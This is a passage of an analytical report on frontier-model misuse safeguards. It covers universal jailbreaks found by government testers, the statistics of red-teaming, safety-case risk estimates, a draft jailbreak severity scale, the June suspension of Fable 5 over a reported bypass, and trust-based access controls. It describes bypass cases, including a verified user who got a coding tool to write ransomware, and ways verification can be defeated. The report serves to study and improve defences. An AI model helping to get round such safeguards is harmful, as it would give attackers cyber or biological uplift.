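The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has been much more successful than these private testers. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within a brief initial testing period. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in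 tasks where the model acts over many steps. The security vendor Penligent reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks in each round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI fixed those specific attacks but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Access may explain part of the difference. When the institute examined an earlier version of OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, the monitoring system's reasoning, and models with certain guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could study the others separately. A criminal would have none of this access. But inside knowledge may be necessary only for finding a jailbreak, and if someone leaks the finished technique, an attacker may be able to use it without knowing how the safeguards work.

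In June, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested two versions of Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic reports that they agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is a useful outside opinion, but Anthropic published it without saying how many attempts the researchers made, how much access they had or what they found, so it is hard to compare with the British results.

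The newest evidence on Anthropic's models is about false positives. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust, but a count of blocks can't support that claim, just as it couldn't for the biology update in August. Stronger evidence would be a test showing that the same attackers do no better against Fable 5.2 than against Fable 5.1.

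### What zero successes can prove

Many of these results have the same form: testers tried many times and never succeeded. Statistics gives a limit on what follows. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

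(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After n independent failed attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n.

Gray Swan's attacker failed on all 100 harmful queries, so by this rule its success rate on similar queries is below about 3%, and may be far lower. The rule doesn't apply to the bug bounty, where 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak. If it did, the rate for universal jailbreaks would be below 0.003% per attempt, which would be strong evidence.

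One reason is that the attempts were not independent. A tester who has an idea may try it in hundreds of slightly different forms, which will all fail if the idea is bad. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Nobody has measured ρ for jailbreaking, but suppose that it was a modest 0.1 and that 100 people made 1,000 attempts each. The 100,000 attempts would then carry as much information as about 990 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.003% to 0.3%.

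Hours of testing have the same problem. What a tester tries in the tenth hour depends on what failed in the first nine, and two testers who have read the same research may spend their time on the same ideas. It may be more realistic to count each team as one try. The approximation 3/n doesn't work for only four teams, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. So OpenAI's four private red teams could all have failed even if half of all comparable teams would succeed. This fits well with the UK institute's results, in which most testers find nothing and then a particularly skilled team finds a way through.

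The other reason is that attackers adapt. The rule assumes that p stays the same from one try to the next, but an attacker learns from each block, so later tries may be much more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Attackers also look for the weakest point instead of choosing at random from the methods testers tried. When one of them finds it, others can copy the technique. The success rate can then jump suddenly from nearly zero to nearly 100%, which an average over earlier attempts would not have predicted.

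Even without these problems, 1,000 hours would be a small test. Finding no universal jailbreaks in that time is compatible with a rate of one every 333 hours. If skilled attackers cost $100 an hour, finding one could cost as little as $33,000. Anthropic expects strong efforts from criminals who could profit from cyberattacks, and that sum would not deter a successful ransomware gang. The bounty therefore could not have shown that finding a universal jailbreak costs enough to deter such attackers.

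Failed attacks are still evidence that the classifiers work. The testers had some advantages over real attackers, such as feedback about blocks and no fear of arrest, and the comparisons between models are informative because the same testers attacked each one. But the results support the claim that a model is harder to break than the last one much better than they support any particular failure rate. A successful attack is far easier to interpret, because finding a universal jailbreak proves that one exists, and the time it took gives a first idea of how much effort it takes.

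### From effort to expected harm

A safety case is an attempt to turn such findings into a decision about release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) gives a complete one for a hypothetical developer. The developer has red-teamers act as malicious users and estimates how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. It then puts the estimate into a model of how many would-be attackers would spend that much effort and how much more harm they would do with the AI system's help. The result is an estimate of risk that the developer can compare with a limit and keep updating after release.

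A simplified estimate of the expected number of additional attacks per year is N × s × u. Here N is the number of people who would try to misuse the model for a catastrophic attack in a year, s is the share of them who get past the safeguards before giving up or losing access, and u is the added chance that someone who gets past the safeguards carries out an attack because of the model's help.

Suppose N is 200 and u is 0.5%. Without safeguards, s is 1 and the AI model causes one additional attack a year on average. Suppose also that red-teaming suggests getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours and several banned accounts, and the developer estimates that only 5% of the 200 would persist and succeed. The expected number drops to 0.05 a year, or one attack every 20 years on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the damage per attack and the benefits of the release. The calculation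 doesn't include these, so whoever makes the decision has to weigh them.

The same calculation shows how much a fast response helps. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, s goes back to 1 until the developer fixes it. The leak adds about 0.02 expected attacks if the fix takes a week and about 0.24 if it takes three months, which is nearly five times the number expected in a whole year without the leak. So a developer could reduce risk more by responding to leaks within days than by doubling the hours it takes to find a jailbreak.

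The main difficulty is that N, s and u are mostly guesses. Red-teaming can measure how many hours a paid tester needs, but not how many malicious people exist or how long one of them would keep trying. A tester stops when the contract ends, but a determined extremist might work for months. If the true N were ten times the guess, the risk would be ten times the estimate, and no test of the classifiers would reveal the mistake. A safety case at least makes the guesses visible, so critics can dispute a particular number instead of a general impression that the safeguards are strong.

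The UK institute set out a similar process in its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). A developer should state what its safeguards have to achieve, describe them, collect evidence about whether they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why all of this is enough. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish a lot about their safeguards and the evidence, but they do less well at stating what the safeguards have to achieve. OpenAI names the disasters it wants to prevent, such as a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system or an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. But it does not publish how much effort an attack would have to take for those disasters to be unlikely enough.

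Work since then has improved the measurements that go into a safety case. OpenAI now checks how well a model works after a jailbreak, because some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the model worse at the task. Its testers first confirm that a jailbreak unlocks blocked behavior, then use ExploitBench to measure how much of the model's hacking ability remains. A jailbreak that ruins the model's performance adds little to u, even if it is easy to find.

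OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers with different budgets. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A safety case needs the resulting curve of success against effort, because an average refusal rate hides the one attempt in a hundred that works. The company assesses whole operations as well as single conversations, since an attacker can take over a trusted user's account, or spread permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products so that a classifier can't detect the plan from any one conversation. The four exploits that Trajectory Labs obtained with a second model support this broader approach.

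Detection is the least documented part of the argument. Anthropic can search its stored traffic for attacks spread over many requests, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show a suspicious pattern. But the published red-team results mostly cover whether testers succeeded, with little on how soon either company would have caught them. A test could measure this by giving testers ordinary accounts without the monitoring team's knowledge, then recording how long each account lasts.

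### Rating the jailbreaks that turn up

Testers will keep finding jailbreaks, so developers also need a way to decide which ones are urgent. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it is developing with its Glasswing partners. Users of the scale first score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
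|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
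| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

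Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, will take the developer a long time to fix, or becomes more dangerous in combination with other open findings. Not allowing them to lower it makes it harder for a company to explain away an embarrassing result.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how a jailbreak's rating depends on the date. A jailbreak that leads a model to this flaw gets a higher level in December 2021 than it does today, when the capability gain is zero and so the rating is CJS-0. The floor therefore limits reviewers' discretion when they rate a jailbreak, but does not keep the jailbreak at that level permanently. The draft has no schedule for re-rating old jailbreaks. This gap would matter more for a jailbreak whose severity had risen, such as a secret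 technique that leaked.

The scale is better than arguing about whether something is a "real" jailbreak, because it separates how much a technique offers an attacker from how easily it spreads. It also gives companies and governments a common vocabulary, as the scoring system for software vulnerabilities does. Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiple of the risk, because adding points then multiplies the underlying risks, as adding logarithms does.

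But adding the scores gives every axis equal weight. A technique that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might give a single expert team a devastating exploit, while the second is a minor nuisance. Reviewers can correct this by raising the first technique's rating, but then the important cases depend on their judgment rather than the formula.

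Another problem is that discoverability can change within minutes. A jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence scores 0 on this axis, but gets the full score if someone posts it online. A developer that uses the lower rating to schedule a fix is relying on nobody else finding the technique. The developer could instead rate the jailbreak as if it will leak, and treat secrecy as giving them a little more time.

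The moving baseline also means that if several companies' models have the same weakness, each company can point to the others and rate its own jailbreak low. The frameworks for capability tiers guard against this with a fixed baseline, which the severity scale lacks.

The draft's most serious weakness is that it does not say who assigns the scores. A developer has an incentive to keep the rating low, and the floor doesn't remove that incentive, because a company that can't lower the total can still choose low scores for the four axes. There is plenty of room to do this, since reasonable people could disagree about whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert, and the developer usually has the best information.

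Such disputes began shortly after Fable 5's launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model, while Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor, including the one in the Amazon report that had led to the model's suspension. Anthropic may well have been right each time, but it was judging its own product.

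The developer also writes the policy that defines a jailbreak. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, so it did not count it as a failure when Gray Swan's attacker got the model to identify some. It might have done so under the stricter rules for Fable 5. The policy change was reasonable, but it means that a drop in the number of jailbreaks doesn't by itself show that the safeguards have become stronger.

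Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Critical is only the top level of the scale, so this would be true even if there had been many jailbreaks rated high. Anthropic's report would be more informative if it included how many jailbreaks the company has confirmed at each level and how long each took to fix, with an outside body scoring at least the disputed ones. The scale also covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic has not published an equivalent for biology, where a jailbreak could do the most damage.

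## What happened when a reported bypass took Claude Fable 5 offline?

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government forced Anthropic to take the model off the market following a report that researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Fable returned on July 1 with a stricter classifier. Anthropic and the government agreed that the model had done something its classifiers normally block, but disagreed about how much that mattered.

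### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release.

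On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon was a surprising source for the complaint because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Its reason for testing the model is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon would confirm only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

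The two sides give different accounts of Friday. Officials describe hours of calls in which they tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source at Anthropic describes a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model.

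The order covered people abroad, noncitizens living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American customers could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have intended the shutdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a call that evening that the order meant the company couldn't have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

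Export controls were an odd choice here. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave that finding some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using such grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad prompts a model on an American server and gets a reply. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

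### The way back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and on Monday they explained the safeguards to officials at the Commerce Department. Chris Fall, who heads the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), helped lead the government's side. Until then, the talks had mostly been between executives and political appointees.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic told DW that these were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The public version stayed offline, so the version with fewer classifiers came back first. The government was evidently relying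 more on who the users were than on what the model would refuse to do.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable the next day, but was still negotiating access to Mythos for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

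### The government's reading

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

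Anthropic had made part of this argument itself by presenting the classifiers as the reason a Mythos-class model was now safe to sell. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reasonably concludes that if someone can easily get past those classifiers, Fable could pose a national security risk large enough to justify government intervention if it came from any other technology.

A mild demonstration would not refute this argument, because researchers may stop once they have proved their point, while an attacker would go on to try the same technique on harder targets. Officials who learned on a Thursday night that a safeguard had failed could not know by Friday how far the failure went, so suspending the model while they found out would have been a defensible precaution.

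The government offered less evidence for its stronger claim, that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Officials maintained this on the calls, Fortune (2026) reports, but never published an example. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review because this kind of letter did not require one.

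Concern about China may have been a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Such access could have justified controls even if Fable's classifiers were flawless. But Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the bypass, and Mowshowitz cites reporting by The Verge that it arose from confusion with a brief incident weeks earlier.

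### Anthropic's reading

Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, described a narrow technique that had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, because applying that standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

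That overstates the problem a little. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos, so the rule would have applied only to the most capable models. But every leading developer was about to have a model that capable, and all of those models would have had jailbreaks.

The best outside evidence for Anthropic's reading comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped with closely related defensive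 work, and the researchers had to complete several further steps by hand. She concluded that Fable had behaved as defenders need it to, and that calling this a bypass was a mistake. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but she seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the report, and her description of the experiment is specific enough for Amazon or the government to correct if it was wrong.

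Anthropic also found that weaker models could match what Fable had done in the Amazon report, which supports the same conclusion. All eight other models it tested could produce the one exploit demonstrated in the report, including Anthropic's small, inexpensive Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, which US export controls do not cover. An attacker who wanted only what was in the report therefore had no reason to use Fable.

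According to Anthropic, CAISI found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, a verdict that also favors the company. The verdict covered both the classifiers in place on June 12 and their replacement, so one part of the Commerce Department appears to have praised the same classifiers whose reported failure had led another part to act. The two judgments could both be right, since even a strong safeguard may be too weak for a dangerous enough model. But CAISI has not published its findings, so outsiders have only Anthropic's summary. The Center for AI Safety notes that officials had reportedly told CAISI only days before to stop making its evaluations public.

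### The test that nobody published

All of this evidence concerns what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable, but the government was worried about what a determined attacker could get with the same technique. Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that would have answered this. It would use real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the software, some using Fable with the reported technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the bypass gave no meaningful uplift.

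Anthropic already had Mythos, the weaker models and a supply of suitable flaws, so the experiment would probably have taken days. If anyone ran it during the negotiations, they did not publish the result. Until someone publishes one, Anthropic's interpretation is better supported, because it is based on a comparison with named models and an outside reading of the report, while the government's is based on an evaluation that nobody outside has seen.

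More worrying evidence was already public. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Fable's launch documents on the UK AI Security Institute's early progress against the model. The institute's testers had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. These results are better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do than the Amazon report is, yet nobody stopped the release over them.

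### The new classifier and its price

To get Fable back online, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targeted the reported behavior. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

The company admitted that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how many more, although there is a precise figure for the classifier's benefit. The number could easily be large, because programmers send far more ordinary debugging requests than attackers send disguised ones. If the classifier wrongly blocked one extra request in 1,000, a million routine requests would produce 1,000 needless blocks.

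Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong that it could not be blocked, but right that blocking it would make the model worse for defenders. She complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders now get answers from a weaker model, and that most of the organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to over-block so that the government does not single them out next.

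If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the behavior the new classifier blocked gave attackers nothing new, so the classifier made little sense as a security measure. The company has presented it as a response to the bypass, but adding it was also one of the things Anthropic had to do to get the export controls lifted. The block would have been more useful if the technique could reach harder flaws, but nobody had shown that it could.

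Less than three months after the suspension, looser rules for Fable 5.1 replaced the stricter setting and permitted broadly what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

### How others judged it

Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter urging the government to lift the controls. It had more than 80 signatures on the first Sunday and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories, who included staff at Nvidia, Adobe and Google, argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

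The number of signatures carries less weight because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without reading the Amazon report. The letter's main argument, that Mythos is ordinary, also goes too far. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in exploits. To defend Fable, it is enough to argue that its classifiers kept those abilities out of reach.

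The suspension harmed customers immediately. Anthropic had just opened Mythos to about 150 more organizations. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses before attackers caught up, and that the suspension shortened the time they had. Even the partners who got Mythos 5 back first went two weeks without it. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, those two weeks were about 7% of the defenders' head start.

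Mowshowitz argues that the government had no reason to include Mythos, since its users already had the abilities that the bypass supposedly unlocked. That is right if the bypass was the concern. But if officials feared that foreign intelligence services would obtain the underlying model, leaving out Mythos, the less restricted version, would have been even stranger.

Foreign politicians worried about their countries' reliance on the model. Al Carns, a British MP, pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a "wake-up call" about depending on technology that another country can switch off. The order also put the UK AI Security Institute at risk of losing access, although its testers had done the most to expose weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

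Some critics doubted that security was the real reason. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that controls on advanced models may sometimes be warranted, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. The public record isn't enough to settle this. A fixed procedure would have made the question less important, because the government would have had to show that it was treating Anthropic like any other developer.

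Several commentators blamed both sides. Mowshowitz said the reported jailbreak was not a jailbreak, but he thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked and made its case afterward. He wanted companies to be in the habit of complying first because a later request might involve a real emergency. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" but held Anthropic partly responsible for making an enemy of the government. In CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic's latest Claude AI model*, Francesco Bailo, a data scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that governments should plan for the consequences of failure because users will get past guardrails and technology will advance faster than regulation.

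Mowshowitz's advice to comply first is sound if a suspension is short and the company can expect a fair hearing. Anthropic had reason to doubt both on June 12, when, by its own account, nobody had told it what the threat was. Complying first also does more harm the more users a model has, and a government that can get a shutdown just by asking has little reason to check its evidence beforehand.

### What was missing on June 12

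The two sides could not settle their argument because they had no common standard. Anthropic asked whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get from other models, while the government asked whether someone had got past the safeguards of an unusually dangerous model. Both could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether Fable should stay online. Anthropic acknowledged on June 30 that developers had no agreed way to tell which jailbreaks were urgent, and that governments had no agreed way to tell when to act. It began drafting its severity scale in response.

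Anthropic and the government had also not agreed on anyone whose verdict both would accept. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the Commerce Department was judging a company the administration was already in conflict with. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic as well as a supplier and competitor. CAISI was the most natural choice to settle the dispute, but it belonged to the department that had issued the order, and its findings reached the public only through Anthropic. CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several developers and rate its severity before officials choose a response. That process would have required the comparison with other models before the suspension instead of after it.

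The response could also have been milder. CNAS lists several steps short of cutting off the public, including patching a single jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, and limiting access to people with a verified identity. Anthropic could also have sent nearly all security-related coding to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks. Fable could already send blocked requests there, and the company was doing much the same with biology. Programmers would have been annoyed, but everyone else could have kept using the model. There is no public sign that either side proposed this. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and, by Anthropic's account, gave it 90 minutes, but the classifier that finally satisfied them took more than two weeks.

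## Should lifting a safeguard depend on trust in the person asking?

When the US government let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, it was relying on who would use the model, not on what the classifiers would block. Developers do the same whenever they lift a block for a vetted customer. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The same request can be harmless or harmful, depending on who makes it and why.
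2. The text of the request does not settle which it is.
3. Users can fake anything they type about themselves.
4. So a developer should lift a block on such requests only if it has evidence about the requester that is hard to fake.

### Testing the premises

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the first premise with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Both a vaccine designer and someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies need the answer. A classifier that sees only the question has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

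Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't help much with such questions. An attacker can split a plainly harmful task into a series of them, get each one answered without a jailbreak, and combine the answers.

The second premise is true only of dual-use requests. A request for help sabotaging a town's water supply can be judged well enough from its text. The third premise is a little too strong, because typed context does provide some evidence, though it is weak. Thousands of lines of a company's private code, for example, would be tedious for an impostor to invent. But an attacker needs only one story that works, and can then reuse it or pass it on.

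The argument also assumes, without showing it, that answering everyone would be too dangerous and refusing everyone would block too much good use. A developer can give an answer to anybody, without asking who they are, if it gives attackers no extra help. If the answer could help to kill millions of people and hardly anyone has a good use for it, the developer should refuse everyone. Trust matters for the requests in between, and how much trust a developer should require depends on the stakes.

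*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) takes a similar position. It proposes restricting dangerous models to vetted groups of users and vetted uses, and adding restrictions for people who often trigger the safety monitors. A developer would then approve a purpose as well as a person, and the person could lose that approval. The paper also treats access restrictions as one layer of protection alongside training, monitoring and protecting the weights. That is more cautious than Wybitul's title, and I think the objections below justify the caution.

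### A rule for when to answer

The rule for setting the safety margin also applies to lifting a safeguard, because the loss from a needless block is the benefit the user would have received. Let p be the chance that a requester is malicious, B the benefit of answering a legitimate user, and H the harm of answering a malicious one. The developer should answer only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, that is, if p is below B / (B + H). Checking the requester is useful because it changes p without changing the request.

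Some invented figures show how much the quality of the check matters. Suppose B is 1, H is 10,000, and 1 requester in 1,000 is malicious. The limit for p is then about 1 in 10,000, so without a check the developer should refuse. Now suppose the developer adds a check that 90% of legitimate requesters pass. The table gives the results for a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious.

| Check | Legitimate requests answered | Malicious requests answered | p among those answered | Benefit minus harm |
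|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −9,001,000 |
| 1% of malicious requesters pass | 899,100 | 10 | About 1 in 90,000 | +799,100 |
| 30% of malicious requesters pass | 899,100 | 300 | About 1 in 3,000 | −2,100,900 |

The developer should answer people who pass the check that lets through 1% of malicious requesters, because that check brings p well under the limit. The check that lets through 30% still removes most attackers but leaves p above the limit, so the developer should refuse even the people who pass it.

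The break-even point is easier to find with odds. The odds that a requester is malicious after passing a check are the odds beforehand multiplied by

(share of malicious requesters who pass) / (share of legitimate requesters who pass)

With these figures, legitimate requesters have to be about ten times as likely to pass as malicious ones. If 90% of legitimate requesters pass, no more than about 9% of malicious ones can. In this sense, a credential is hard to fake to the extent that legitimate requesters can produce it more often than malicious ones can.

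A check that is good enough for one field can be far too weak for another. If H were 1,000,000, as it might be for work on dangerous pathogens, the limit for p would be about 1 in a million, and even the better check would fail. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 malicious requesters could pass.

The initial share of malicious requesters can also rise once people know the program exists, because most honest users won't bother to apply, while attackers have a strong reason to. If 1 applicant in 100 is malicious instead of 1 in 1,000, the better check reduces p only to about 1 in 8,900, slightly above the original limit. A developer therefore can't estimate the share of malicious applicants from ordinary traffic.

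All these quantities are hard to measure, but the pass rate for malicious requesters is the easiest to test. Red-teamers could apply to an access program with forged papers or a shell company, just as they attack classifiers with disguised prompts.

### What "trust" can mean

A developer that says it trusts a customer could mean at least six things, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

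| Component | What the developer learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real, named person or company stands behind the account | What they intend to do |
| Affiliation | A known institution employs them | Whether the institution and this employee are honest |
| Competence | They understand the work and its dangers | Whether they will use the skill well |
| Authorization for the target | The system's owner, or a body that oversees the research, has approved this work | Whether they will stay within the approval |
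| Account security | The person typing is the person who passed the checks | Whether that person is honest |
| Past conduct | Earlier requests fit the stated purpose | Whether later ones will |

Checking a person's identity reveals little about their intent, but it is cheap and makes them easier to hold responsible. Wybitul puts the cost of commercial ID services at under $2 per user and values them mainly because they deter abuse and leave a trail for investigators. Competence can be a reason for or against lifting a safeguard, because a trained virologist is less likely than an amateur to cause an accident but more likely to succeed at an attack.

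In security work, authorization for the target matters most. A penetration tester could use the same request to do a job on a client's network or to commit a crime against a stranger's, and the tester's identity, affiliation, competence and past conduct would be the same in both cases. Authorization is awkward to verify because anyone can forge a letter of permission. For websites, a developer could borrow a method from the companies that issue security certificates, which ask applicants to prove they control a site by placing a code on it.

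Helton, who does red-team work, compares Anthropic's verification program with the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Under these rules, a bank confirms who a customer is, learns what that customer's normal activity looks like, and watches riskier customers more closely. The comparison is useful because it suggests that vetting should continue after approval. Helton applied to the program in April 2026, and Anthropic approved the application a few days later with a warning that writing ransomware remained off limits. Helton then got Anthropic's coding tool to write ransomware. This is one person's experience with an older model, Opus 4.7, but it illustrates how approving someone after an identity check can remove more protection than the developer intended.

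Developers can also make trust depend on conduct. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* gives the case of university virologists who get access after verification and lose it if they break the terms of service. The threat of a ban works best on people who have a career to lose, and does little to stop someone who needs the model only once.

The effects of several checks can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. Two checks that each stop 90% of malicious requesters would then stop 99% together. But someone who steals a verified account gets its owner's identity, employer, qualifications and good record all at once. If 2% of malicious requesters can get such an account, at least 2% will pass however many certificates the developer asks for. Better login security would then reduce p more than a seventh or eighth document would.

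### Wybitul's framework

Wybitul proposes a system that bases access to sensitive knowledge on users' credentials. The developer and experts in each field sort the knowledge into categories by risk and set the verification each category requires. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to produce an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, the system refuses and names the missing verification. If the classification is uncertain, the system can answer but log the exchange for extra review.

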